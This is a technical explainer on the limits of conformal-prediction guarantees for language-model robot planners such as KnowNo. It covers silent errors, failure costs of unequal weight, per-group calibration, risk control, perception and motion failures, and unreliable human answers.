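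## Errors that an average success rate can hide

Even when new tasks closely resemble the calibration tasks, a robot can succeed on 85% of them and still fail on nearly every instruction of one kind. The guarantee covers the average over all tasks, not the chance of success on the instruction a person has just spoken, on instructions that involve a microwave, or on the tasks where the robot acts without asking.

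### Average coverage and coverage for each case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. With 95% average coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right more than 95% of the time for everyone else. Conditional coverage would require a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

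A robot can meet its average success target while failing often on one group of tasks. If the overall failure rate is at most ε and the group makes up a share g of all tasks, the failure rate within the group is at most ε/g. At a target of 85%, a group containing half the tasks can fail up to 30% of the time, and a group containing 15% or less can fail every time. If one instruction in ten involves the microwave, a robot that gets all of those wrong and 95% of the others right still exceeds the 85% target.

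### When the robot acts without asking

The tasks on which the robot doesn't ask are one such group. If h is the help rate, their share is 1 − h, which gives:

failure rate when the robot doesn't ask ≤ ε / (1 − h)

With GPT-4 Turbo in the safety kitchen, KnowNo asked for help on 77.5% of tasks at ε = 0.15, which sets a target of at most 15% failures. Over 1,000 such tasks, the robot would ask for help on 775 and act alone on 225, and it could fail on up to 150 and still meet the target. If all 150 failures happened when the robot acted alone, it would be wrong on 67% of those 225 tasks.

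The more often a robot asks for help, the less its overall success target limits its error rate when it acts alone. A robot that asks on 85% of tasks could be wrong every time it acts alone and still meet an 85% target, because the person chooses the right action when asked. At a help rate of 77.5%, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% when the robot acts alone would require a target of about 99% (ε = 0.05 × 0.225). Raising the target would also raise the help rate, so even 99% would probably not be enough.

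Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive an exact version for classifiers with two labels that give an answer only when the prediction set holds one label. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the error rate of the answers given is:

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

A robot has five options, so a prediction set of two, three or four can also miss the correct one. Each such miss leaves one fewer that can happen silently, so the formula gives an upper limit on the robot's silent misses. An engineer can compute this limit from a log of the robot's prediction sets, without knowing the right answers.

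The limit falls when more of the sets hold a single option. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a way to achieve this at the same coverage, often cutting the share of larger sets by about 20%. If KnowNo's help rate fell by a fifth, to 62%, the limit would drop from 67% to 39%. The target would still permit 150 failures in 1,000 tasks, and more of them might happen without a request for help because the robot would ask less often.

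### What the over-step rate measures

Liang and colleagues measured an over-step rate, which is close to the failure rate on tasks where the robot did not ask for help. It is the share of those tasks on which the robot's single option was wrong or more confident than the instruction allowed. The table compares this rate with the limit for ε = 0.15.

| Method, tasks and model | Help rate | Limit ε/(1 − h) | Over-step rate |
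|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, safety kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 77.5% | 67% | 35.3% |
| KnowNo, safety kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 27.3% |
| KnowNo, original kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 54% | 37.5% |
| KnowNo, original kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 59% | 58.8% |
| Introspective planning, safety kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 63.0% | 41% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, original kitchen, GPT-4 Turbo | 60.5% | 38% | 25.3% |

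The over-step rate counts lucky guesses on ambiguous tasks as well as errors. For example, Auto-CoT, one of the uncalibrated prompts, had an over-step rate of 19.3% on the original kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, or about 11 of the 56 tasks on which it didn't ask for help. But it failed on only six of the 200 tasks (3%), so at least five of the 11 over-steps must have given the person what they wanted.

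KnowNo's 35.3% in the safety kitchen corresponds to about 16 of the 45 tasks on which it acted alone. It failed on 31 tasks altogether, so at least about half of its failures came on tasks where it asked for help. Its error rate when acting alone was at most about 35%, which is well below the 67% that the guarantee allows but high for a robot that appears certain.

When told to "Put the soda in the drawer", KnowNo acted without asking for help and guessed correctly by luck. Four actions fitted the instruction, and the trial counted as a success only because the person happened to mean the Coke and the top drawer. Ren and colleagues list this task among several on which KnowNo avoids a question that the cumulative rule would have asked. The cumulative rule kept three of the four actions, and its question would have been sensible.

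If people are equally likely to mean either can and either drawer, a robot that always makes the same choice without asking is right one time in four. It could still succeed on 85% of its tasks if such instructions made up no more than a fifth of them and it handled everything else perfectly. The correct guesses are included in the success rate, but every choice made without asking adds to the over-step rate, whether or not it was correct. The over-step rate is therefore a better warning for someone who will give the same instruction again.

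### Failures that differ in cost

Under the guarantee, every failure counts the same.

| What happens | Counted as | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks, none of its options is right, and the person halts it | Failure | A few seconds |
| The robot silently puts the Coke in the wrong drawer | Failure | Someone has to move it |
| The robot silently throws a full cup in the bin | Failure | A spilled drink |
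| The robot silently puts a metal bowl in the microwave | Failure | Possibly a fire |
| The robot guesses the right drawer | Success | None this time |

A robot that asks a useless question on 15% of its tasks has the same success rate as one that puts metal in the microwave on 15% of them.

Liang and colleagues' unsafe rate captures some of the worst errors by measuring the share of all tasks on which the planner was certain and its action was unsafe. In the safety kitchen with GPT-4 Turbo, an uncalibrated prompt with reasoning and the calibrated version of introspective planning both succeeded on 87.5% of tasks. However, the robot would have carried out eight unsafe actions in 200 tasks with the prompt and three with introspective planning. KnowNo had a slightly lower success rate, 84.5%, but would have led to only two unsafe actions. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but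 they show that the success rate is a poor guide to safety.

The problem was more pronounced in a further test in which every task involved a safety decision. KnowNo's success rate was 83%, almost unchanged, but 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% in the full safety kitchen. It acted alone on only 22% of these tasks, so on at least 42% the robot offered the person an unsafe option, such as a choice between the plastic bowl and the metal one for the microwave. Each of these cases counted as a success if the set also contained the right option. That is reasonable if the person knows not to put metal in a microwave, but less so for a child or a distracted cook. With the direct version of introspective planning, only 6% of the sets contained an unsafe option.

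Liang and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty, and that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to behaviour that is not safe enough. The method applies the same threshold to a near tie between two drawers as to a near tie between a safe bowl and a dangerous one.

### Calibrating each kind of task separately

An engineer who cares about microwave tasks can calibrate on them alone. Mondrian conformal prediction does this for every kind of task, computing a separate threshold for each so that the coverage guarantee holds within each kind. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that each kind can also have its own error rate, so a user could choose 80% coverage for drawers and 99% for anything that gets hot.

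If the 400 kitchen tasks divide evenly among the seven types of instruction, a separate threshold for each type rests on only 57 tasks. With the correction for a single calibration set, a target of 85% then requires setting the threshold at the 55th-lowest of the 57 nonconformity scores. This raises average coverage to about 95%, compared with 89% when all 400 tasks share one threshold, and the robot would ask many more questions as a result. Collecting 400 tasks of each type would avoid most of these extra questions but take about ten and a half hours of labelling. A 99% target for hot appliances needs at least 459 tasks of that kind.

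Software must also recognise the kind of task before the robot acts. It can look for the word "microwave" or an oven in the scene description. Ambiguous instructions are harder to detect, since a planner that could detect them reliably would hardly need calibration. If a program guesses, the guarantee applies to the tasks that the program labels ambiguous, which may differ from the tasks that are actually ambiguous.

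Guaranteeing 85% for every possible group, including ones nobody thought of, is much harder. An overall target of 98.5% would achieve it for all groups that make up at least a tenth of the tasks, because even if every error fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.015/0.1 = 0.15. Barber and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory because such a high target makes the prediction sets very large. But they prove, for numerical predictions, that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. The practical course is to choose a few important groups and calibrate for those.

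### Weighting failures by harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses, so an engineer can count a fire as worse than a misplaced can. Each calibration task gets a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the threshold. The engineer picks a budget α and uses the highest threshold at which:

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new task. If every miss has a loss of 1, the procedure is the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

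Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 on tasks that could end in a fire and 0.05 on tasks where the worst outcome is a wrong drawer. With 400 calibration tasks and a limit of 0.02 on expected loss, the calibration losses may add up to 7.02. That allows seven misses on fire-risk tasks, 140 on drawer tasks, or three on fire-risk tasks and 80 on drawer tasks. A robot that improves on drawer tasks can therefore miss more often on fire-risk tasks. The engineer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for fire-risk misses, but a limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration tasks, even if the robot never misses.

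The guarantee from Angelopoulos and colleagues requires that the tasks be exchangeable and that the loss never rise as the prediction set grows. Weighting each miss by the worst outcome of its task meets the second condition. Measuring the harm the robot does when it acts without asking would not, because that harm can rise as the set grows. If the set is empty, the robot asks and does no harm. Adding one wrong option makes it act and possibly start a fire, and adding another makes it ask again. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is still an average over calibration sets and tasks.

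*CORA* (2026) applies risk control to agents that operate mobile phone apps. The agent proposes an action and carries it out only if its risk score is below a limit. Raising the limit never reduces the number of harmful actions let through, so the loss meets the condition for risk control. With a risk target of 1% and 400 calibration cases, the limit may let through at most three harmful actions from those cases. *CORA* describes the 1% as the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula averages over all proposed actions, including those the agent holds back. If the agent held back 77.5% of them, a 1% average would allow up to 4.4% of the actions it carried out to be harmful.

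A tight harm budget usually means handing over more decisions. In an example from *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), where chat answers are rated from 0 to 3 for severity, a helpful model answers some questions and a rule that picks the safest answer handles the rest. The helpful model alone had an average excess severity of 0.68. Under a budget of 0.30, the combination kept 63% of that model's helpfulness but handed over about 72% of the questions to the rule.

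Risk control can also account for what happens after the robot acts. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the ask-or-act threshold for robots whose model directly controls their movements. It evaluates each threshold on complete task runs, so an early mistake that ruins a later step counts. It still measures only whether the task succeeded, so a failure that causes a spill counts the same as one that causes a fire.

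### Calibrating only on tasks without a question

Most users probably want a guarantee for the tasks on which the robot acts alone. This is hard to give because the threshold determines which calibration tasks those are. Suppose the robot acts alone on 100 calibration tasks and gets 10 wrong. A lower threshold then makes it ask for help on 40 of these tasks, all of which it would have got right. It still gets 10 of the remaining 60 wrong, so its error rate when acting alone rises from 10% to 17% even though it asks for help more often.

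Ordinary risk control does not allow for a rate that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses, but its guarantees include an additional error allowance. In one of its results, on predictions for separate groups, the allowance shrinks with more calibration data but grows as the group gets smaller. If the same held for tasks a robot does without asking for help, the guarantee for those tasks would be weakest for robots that seldom act alone.

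A simpler approach is to set the threshold as usual, then run the robot on new tasks and check the actions it takes without asking for help. If 90 in a row are right, the error rate for such actions is below 5% with 99% confidence. At a help rate of 77.5%, the robot needs about 400 tasks to produce 90 of them. This method measures the error rate but doesn't let the user choose it. An engineer who changes the threshold after seeing the result has to repeat the test with new tasks.

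An engineer can also vary ε and plot the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases referred to a person. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend using such curves to choose an acceptable compromise, but there may not be one. On one of their data sets, no setting brought the share of refused predictions below about 60%.

### Why no method covers every case

Calibrating on ever smaller groups can't produce a useful guarantee for each individual task. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem showing that, for numerical predictions, any method that guarantees coverage for each case, whatever the distribution of the data, must give infinitely wide ranges on average at almost every input that doesn't repeat. For a robot, the equivalent would be a set that is useless as a guide to action, which *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) calls a trivial prediction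 set.

Old tasks provide no evidence about a new scene unless we assume that similar scenes have similar answers. Without that assumption, any of the five options could be correct, however low its score. To guarantee an 85% chance of keeping the correct option in the new scene, the robot would have to keep each option with a probability of at least 85%, as it would if the scores were random.

Inputs that recur are an exception, because an engineer can calibrate on the repeats. A planner works from text, so the same instruction and list of objects could come up again. But a set of 400 tasks will contain few exact repeats, because the kitchen's 18 objects form 816 different groups of three, even before counting differences in the instructions.

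*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several weaker guarantees that remain possible, including coverage within groups and coverage for each type of correct answer. Another requires coverage errors to average to zero when tasks are weighted differently. If microwave tasks have a weight of one and all others zero, this is the same as calibrating for microwave tasks.

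For some dangers, an engineer can avoid relying on a success rate. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) recommend an independently verified check for errors that matter even when they are rare. A program that refuses any plan to put metal in the microwave would reject a plan to heat the metal bowl there, whatever score the language model gave it, as long as the object detector had identified the bowl as metal. A second language model is a weaker safeguard. In an experiment they describe, GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. No fixed rule can determine which drawer a person has in mind, so the robot still has to decide when to ask about that.

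## Failures outside the guarantee: perception, motion and the person

A program that keeps metal out of the microwave works only if the detector has recognised the metal. KnowNo's guarantee depends on the detector too, and on more besides. Coverage puts the right option in the prediction set, but the robot completes the task only if three further conditions hold:

- The text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.
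- The person answers truthfully and picks the right option.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

Ren and colleagues list all three conditions among their limitations. They state their formal results as a "task completion rate", but without these conditions the proof covers only whether the right option is in the set. The assumptions behind HERACLEs are at least as strong. Wang and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own position and the label and location of every object, and performs every skill without error.

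### When the detector is wrong

In the food-sorting test, the object detector often had trouble telling apart dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty. Ren and colleagues changed the task distribution so that such items did not appear together.

The simulated person liked peanut butter and disliked meat patties, so a mix-up would have put both on the wrong plates. The language model could not have detected the error, because the list of objects in its prompt stays the same when the detector swaps the two labels. The model can correctly choose "put the peanut butter on the blue plate", and the arm will still pick up the meat patty. Asking the person wouldn't help, because the question is about preferences and the error is in the objects' positions.

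The measured plan success of 76% therefore applies only to tables without such pairs. The guarantee still holds for whatever distribution the calibration and test tasks share, but the claim is limited to scenes that the detector can handle. Peanut butter and meat patty would have appeared together on only about 1% of randomly drawn tables, but Ren and colleagues don't say how many other pairs they kept apart. People at home won't keep such pairs apart.

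"Robots That Ask For Help" assumed that the objects' positions were known and used scripted movements for some of its hard kitchen tasks, including its best-known example, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. These tasks therefore did not fully test perception or motion.

Calibration could cover some detector errors. Ren and colleagues' calibration tasks came from a program that specified what was in each scene. An engineer could instead set up real scenes, run the detector on them, and have the labeller judge the options by what is actually on the counter. If the detector missed the Coke, the right label might be "an option not listed here", and a low score for that option would help lower the threshold. But the engineer would have to arrange 400 counters by hand, and labels the detector had swapped would still go unnoticed until the arm moved.

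*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calibrates the vision model separately. It computes nonconformity scores from labelled images, as one minus the model's confidence in the true class. For a new image, it finds the error rate at which the prediction set holds only the top class, and uses that rate to measure how far the perception can be trusted. The robot can then look again when the perception is uncertain, and ask for help only when the plan is uncertain. But conformal prediction guarantees coverage for an error rate fixed in advance. An error rate computed from the new image doesn't give the probability that this particular label is right.

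### When the motion fails

The kitchen robot met its 85% success target for plans but not for finished tasks. At a help rate of 67%, plan success was 87% and task success was 76%. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to the low-level controller, whose actions succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying 87% by 86% gives 75%, close to the measured 76%. The version that never asked for help had a similar gap, with 62% plan success and 51% task success.

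A higher target would hardly close this gap. To finish 85% of tasks with a controller that works 86% of the time, the robot would need correct plans on almost 99% of them. That would require at least 394 calibration tasks, and the robot would probably have to ask for help on nearly every task. No target could raise task success above 86%, because the person can tell the robot which drawer to use but can't improve its grip on the can.

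The food-sorting arm did much better, with one failed pick-and-place in 50 trials. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the precise object outlines from a separate image-segmentation model. They also stuck clear tape on some toys, such as the donut and the waffle, so that the suction gripper could hold them. Reliable motion matters more as plans get longer. If each action independently succeeded 86% of the time, a robot would complete three in a row 64% of the time.

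### When the person answers

Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the person helps faithfully, and note that their setup doesn't account for human error. A person might misread the options, answer in a hurry, or not know which bowl is safe.

The person's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In food sorting, simple rules turned a choice between two plates into "Do you like peanut butter or not?", which almost anyone can answer. In the kitchen, a language model wrote the question from the prediction set, a step that calibration doesn't cover. If the model left out an option or described one badly, the person might be unable to choose the right action even though the set contained it.

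A hurried person might accept the first option listed. If the robot lists the options from highest to lowest score, as Ren and colleagues do for some longer tasks, this person always picks the highest-scoring one. The robot then does no better than one that never asks, and in the kitchen its plan success rate falls from 87% to about 62%. If the person answered a random one in five questions this way, the rate would fall to about 82%.

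KnowNo has no rule for what to do when nobody answers, and studies of people helping robots give some reason to expect slow or missing answers. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people reacted to a robot's errors outside the laboratory. They took 19 seconds on average to react, with wide variation, and volunteered information about 58% of the errors. After several errors, people disengaged in 46% of interactions, for example by looking at a phone or walking away. In 69% they physically stepped in to help, so both happened in some interactions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 13 interactions, so they are rough.

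Children can be even harder to rely on. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), children took longer to respond with each successive robot error, and their response times varied more. When the robot interrupted a child's answer with a new question, 21 of 25 children switched to the new question and two continued with the old one. A household robot that asks again too soon could miss the answer to its first question.

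People may also not see a problem that the robot needs them to solve. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), 38 people worked in pairs with a robot that malfunctioned and asked for help. Three of them did not regard its behaviour as a malfunction, because it could recover with their assistance. Their view is favourable to a robot that asks, but it doesn't show that the help was correct. The user study in *VADER* (2024) compared a robot that asked for help with one that didn't, and found that people believed they could help when asked. This is also a self-report, and people can be confident in a wrong answer.

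Questions also burden the person. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) varied the robot's distance from the person when it asked a question, the timing of the question, and its content. Participants rated the robot as helpful and slightly distracting, and the interaction as not very comfortable. KnowNo's threshold does not adjust for this burden and is the same whether the person is sitting idle or carrying a hot pan.

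An engineer who knows roughly how often people answer wrongly can allow for it. If at most 5% of answers are wrong, they can cause at most 5% of tasks to fail, even if the robot asks every time. Calibrating for 90% then keeps plan success at 85% or more. But the 5% may not stay fixed, because a higher success target means more questions and longer lists of options, and a tired person may answer those less carefully.

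Calibrating directly on real answers is harder. Lowering the threshold can add the right option to one set and a tempting wrong option to another, so plan success could rise or fall, but ordinary risk control requires it to change in only one direction. The engineer would also need answers to the list that each threshold produces, and someone who has already seen the short list will be influenced by it when answering the long one.

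### An error budget for the kitchen

A union bound gives a lower limit on the probability of task success without assuming anything about how the errors are related. It adds the probabilities of the separate failures, and the chance that the task fails is at most that total. For the kitchen robot, the 15% comes from the user's target and the 14% from the controller. The 5% for wrong answers is illustrative, since the studies of helpers above don't measure how often people choose the wrong option from a prediction set.

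| Source of failure | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| The prediction set misses the right option | 15% |
| The motion fails | 14% |
| The person answers wrongly (5% of the 67% of tasks with a question) | 3.4% |
| Total, at most | 32.4% |

The lower bound on task success is therefore about 68%, although the user asked for 85%. If the three failures were independent, task success would be about 71%. Without wrong answers, the lower bound would also be 71%, and the measured task success of 76% is consistent with that bound. Detector errors that never appear in the plan would have to be counted separately.

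Under the same budget, halving the motion failures to 7% raises the floor to about 75%. Raising the planning target to 95% raises the floor to at least 76%, even if the robot then asks for help every time, but it leads to many more questions. Neither change is enough to guarantee 85%. With a 95% planning target and 5% wrong answers, the motion would have to succeed at least 95% of the time to reach that level.

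### Bringing the body into the scores

A planner's letter scores can't supply the missing information about motion. Lin and colleagues point out that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and that introspection on the model can't estimate it. A language model given only the text "a Coke, a Sprite and a sponge" has no information about whether a can is wet.

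One remedy multiplies the letter score by an estimate of whether the action is feasible. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, tried several such estimates:

- A text check gives 1 if every object in the option is on the list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise.
- A perception check averages a vision model's confidence that the objects are in the camera image.
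- A prompt asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe", and uses the probability that it answers "True".

On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, with GPT-4 as the planner, combining the text check and the prompt worked best. At a 70% success rate, its help rate was more than a third lower than that of earlier methods. The prompt can also reject putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which the text check alone would accept.

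This method needs little extra data, but it doesn't measure whether a particular robot can carry out the motion. An action can be possible and safe but still beyond that robot's gripper. The text check relies on the same detector that may have made the mistake, so if the detector misses the Coke, the right option scores zero. Mullen and Manocha swept the threshold over a wide range instead of calibrating it, so their results show a better trade-off between success and help but don't let the user choose a success rate. An engineer could run conformal calibration on the combined scores, but the guarantee would still apply only to plans.

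Wang and colleagues suggest instead multiplying the planner's confidence by a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position, such as one from SayCan's value functions, and then calibrating the product. They leave this to future work. It would need training data for every skill, in addition to the labelled tasks.

Multiplying each action's score by its chance of success helps the robot choose between actions, but it combines uncertainty about what the person wants with uncertainty about whether the robot can do it, and the two need different remedies. Suppose the top drawer scores 0.55 and the middle drawer 0.35, while the robot can open the top one 60% of the time and the middle one 95% of the time. Both products are about 0.33, so the robot asks. If the person wants the top drawer, the robot still has a 40% chance of failing to open it.

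Calibration can't account for execution failures just by labelling an action correct only if it also succeeds physically. In the kitchen, about 56 of the 400 calibration tasks would then have no correct option. With an 85% target, the corrected rule allows at most 43 such tasks. With more than that, the threshold drops to zero and the robot keeps every option. The procedure also needs an option that means "I can't do this".

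### An option for what the robot cannot do

In Yuan and colleagues' system, the robot draws ten possible movements from its low-level policy, and a learned world model predicts what the camera would see after each. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". These descriptions, along with "none of the above", become the options in a multiple-choice question. Yuan and colleagues then calibrate on whole tasks, as KnowNo does.

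The options now come from movements the policy produces. If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to correct its movement by remote control, and uses the correction to train a small additional policy.

The model has to notice when the movement that the person wants is missing from the list. In one example, the person asks for the block to go in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and every sampled movement uses the right hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours the right hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each, and then score the options under each meaning:

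P(option) = Σ P(meaning) × P(option | meaning)

If the model assigns a 30% probability to the person being left-handed, about 0.30 of the score goes to "none of the above", because no sampled movement suits a left-handed person.

This makes the guarantee account for the limits of the low-level policy, but it also changes what counts as success. Under an 85% target, a task counts as a success if the robot either picks a suitable movement or correctly asks for help, including physical help. A robot that could not complete any task on its own would therefore still meet the target if it always recognised this and asked for help.

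The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. If the world model predicts a firm grip and the cup slips, the calibration doesn't account for the error. The guarantee still depends on the person answering correctly.

The approach needs far more data than KnowNo. For each of two tasks on a physical arm, Yuan and colleagues trained the policy on 100 demonstrations, then trained the world model on the same demonstrations plus 250 runs of the policy. They then labelled 80 calibration tasks, executing the correct movement at each stage to obtain the next scene. After the robot learns from a correction, its movements change, so the engineer has to calibrate again.

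In return, the robot asked for less physical help. In the cup-moving task, the person's corrections took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The 6% counts each spoken clarification as a single step, which understates the effort if the person has to stop what they're doing to answer.

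### Catching failures while they happen

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, have no separate list of plans to calibrate. Much of the work on them, including *SAFE* (2025) and *SAFECAST* (2026), instead tries to detect failures during a task. *Foresight* (2026) compares what a world model predicts with what the robot then observes, and raises an alarm when a failure score crosses a conformal threshold that varies during the task. In one run, the robot dropped a book while carrying it to its compartment, and the alarm came before the run ended.

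An alarm is most useful if the robot can try again, which it can't after dropping a cup of coffee. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the kitchen robot's failed motions, every one of them can be undone, and a second attempt also succeeds 86% of the time. Motion success then rises from 86% to about 96%, which raises the floor in the error budget from 68% to 77% without any extra questions about the plan.

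Detectors also make mistakes. *Guardian* (2025) uses a vision-language model to check plans and their execution. In one failure, the model detected that the robot had moved a pot to the right-hand burner but missed that the pot was in the wrong position relative to the burner. In another, it missed that an object was upside down.

What a calibrated alarm guarantees also depends on the runs used to calibrate it. Engineers usually use successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Foresight* uses error rates from 2% to 20%, depending on the test. If the threshold were calibrated on successful runs, a 20% rate would mean interrupting up to one in five good runs. To guarantee that an alarm catches 95% of failures, with the same 99% confidence as KnowNo's calibration, an engineer would need at least 90 recorded failures. At a failure rate of 14%, the kitchen robot would have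 to attempt about 640 tasks to produce them.
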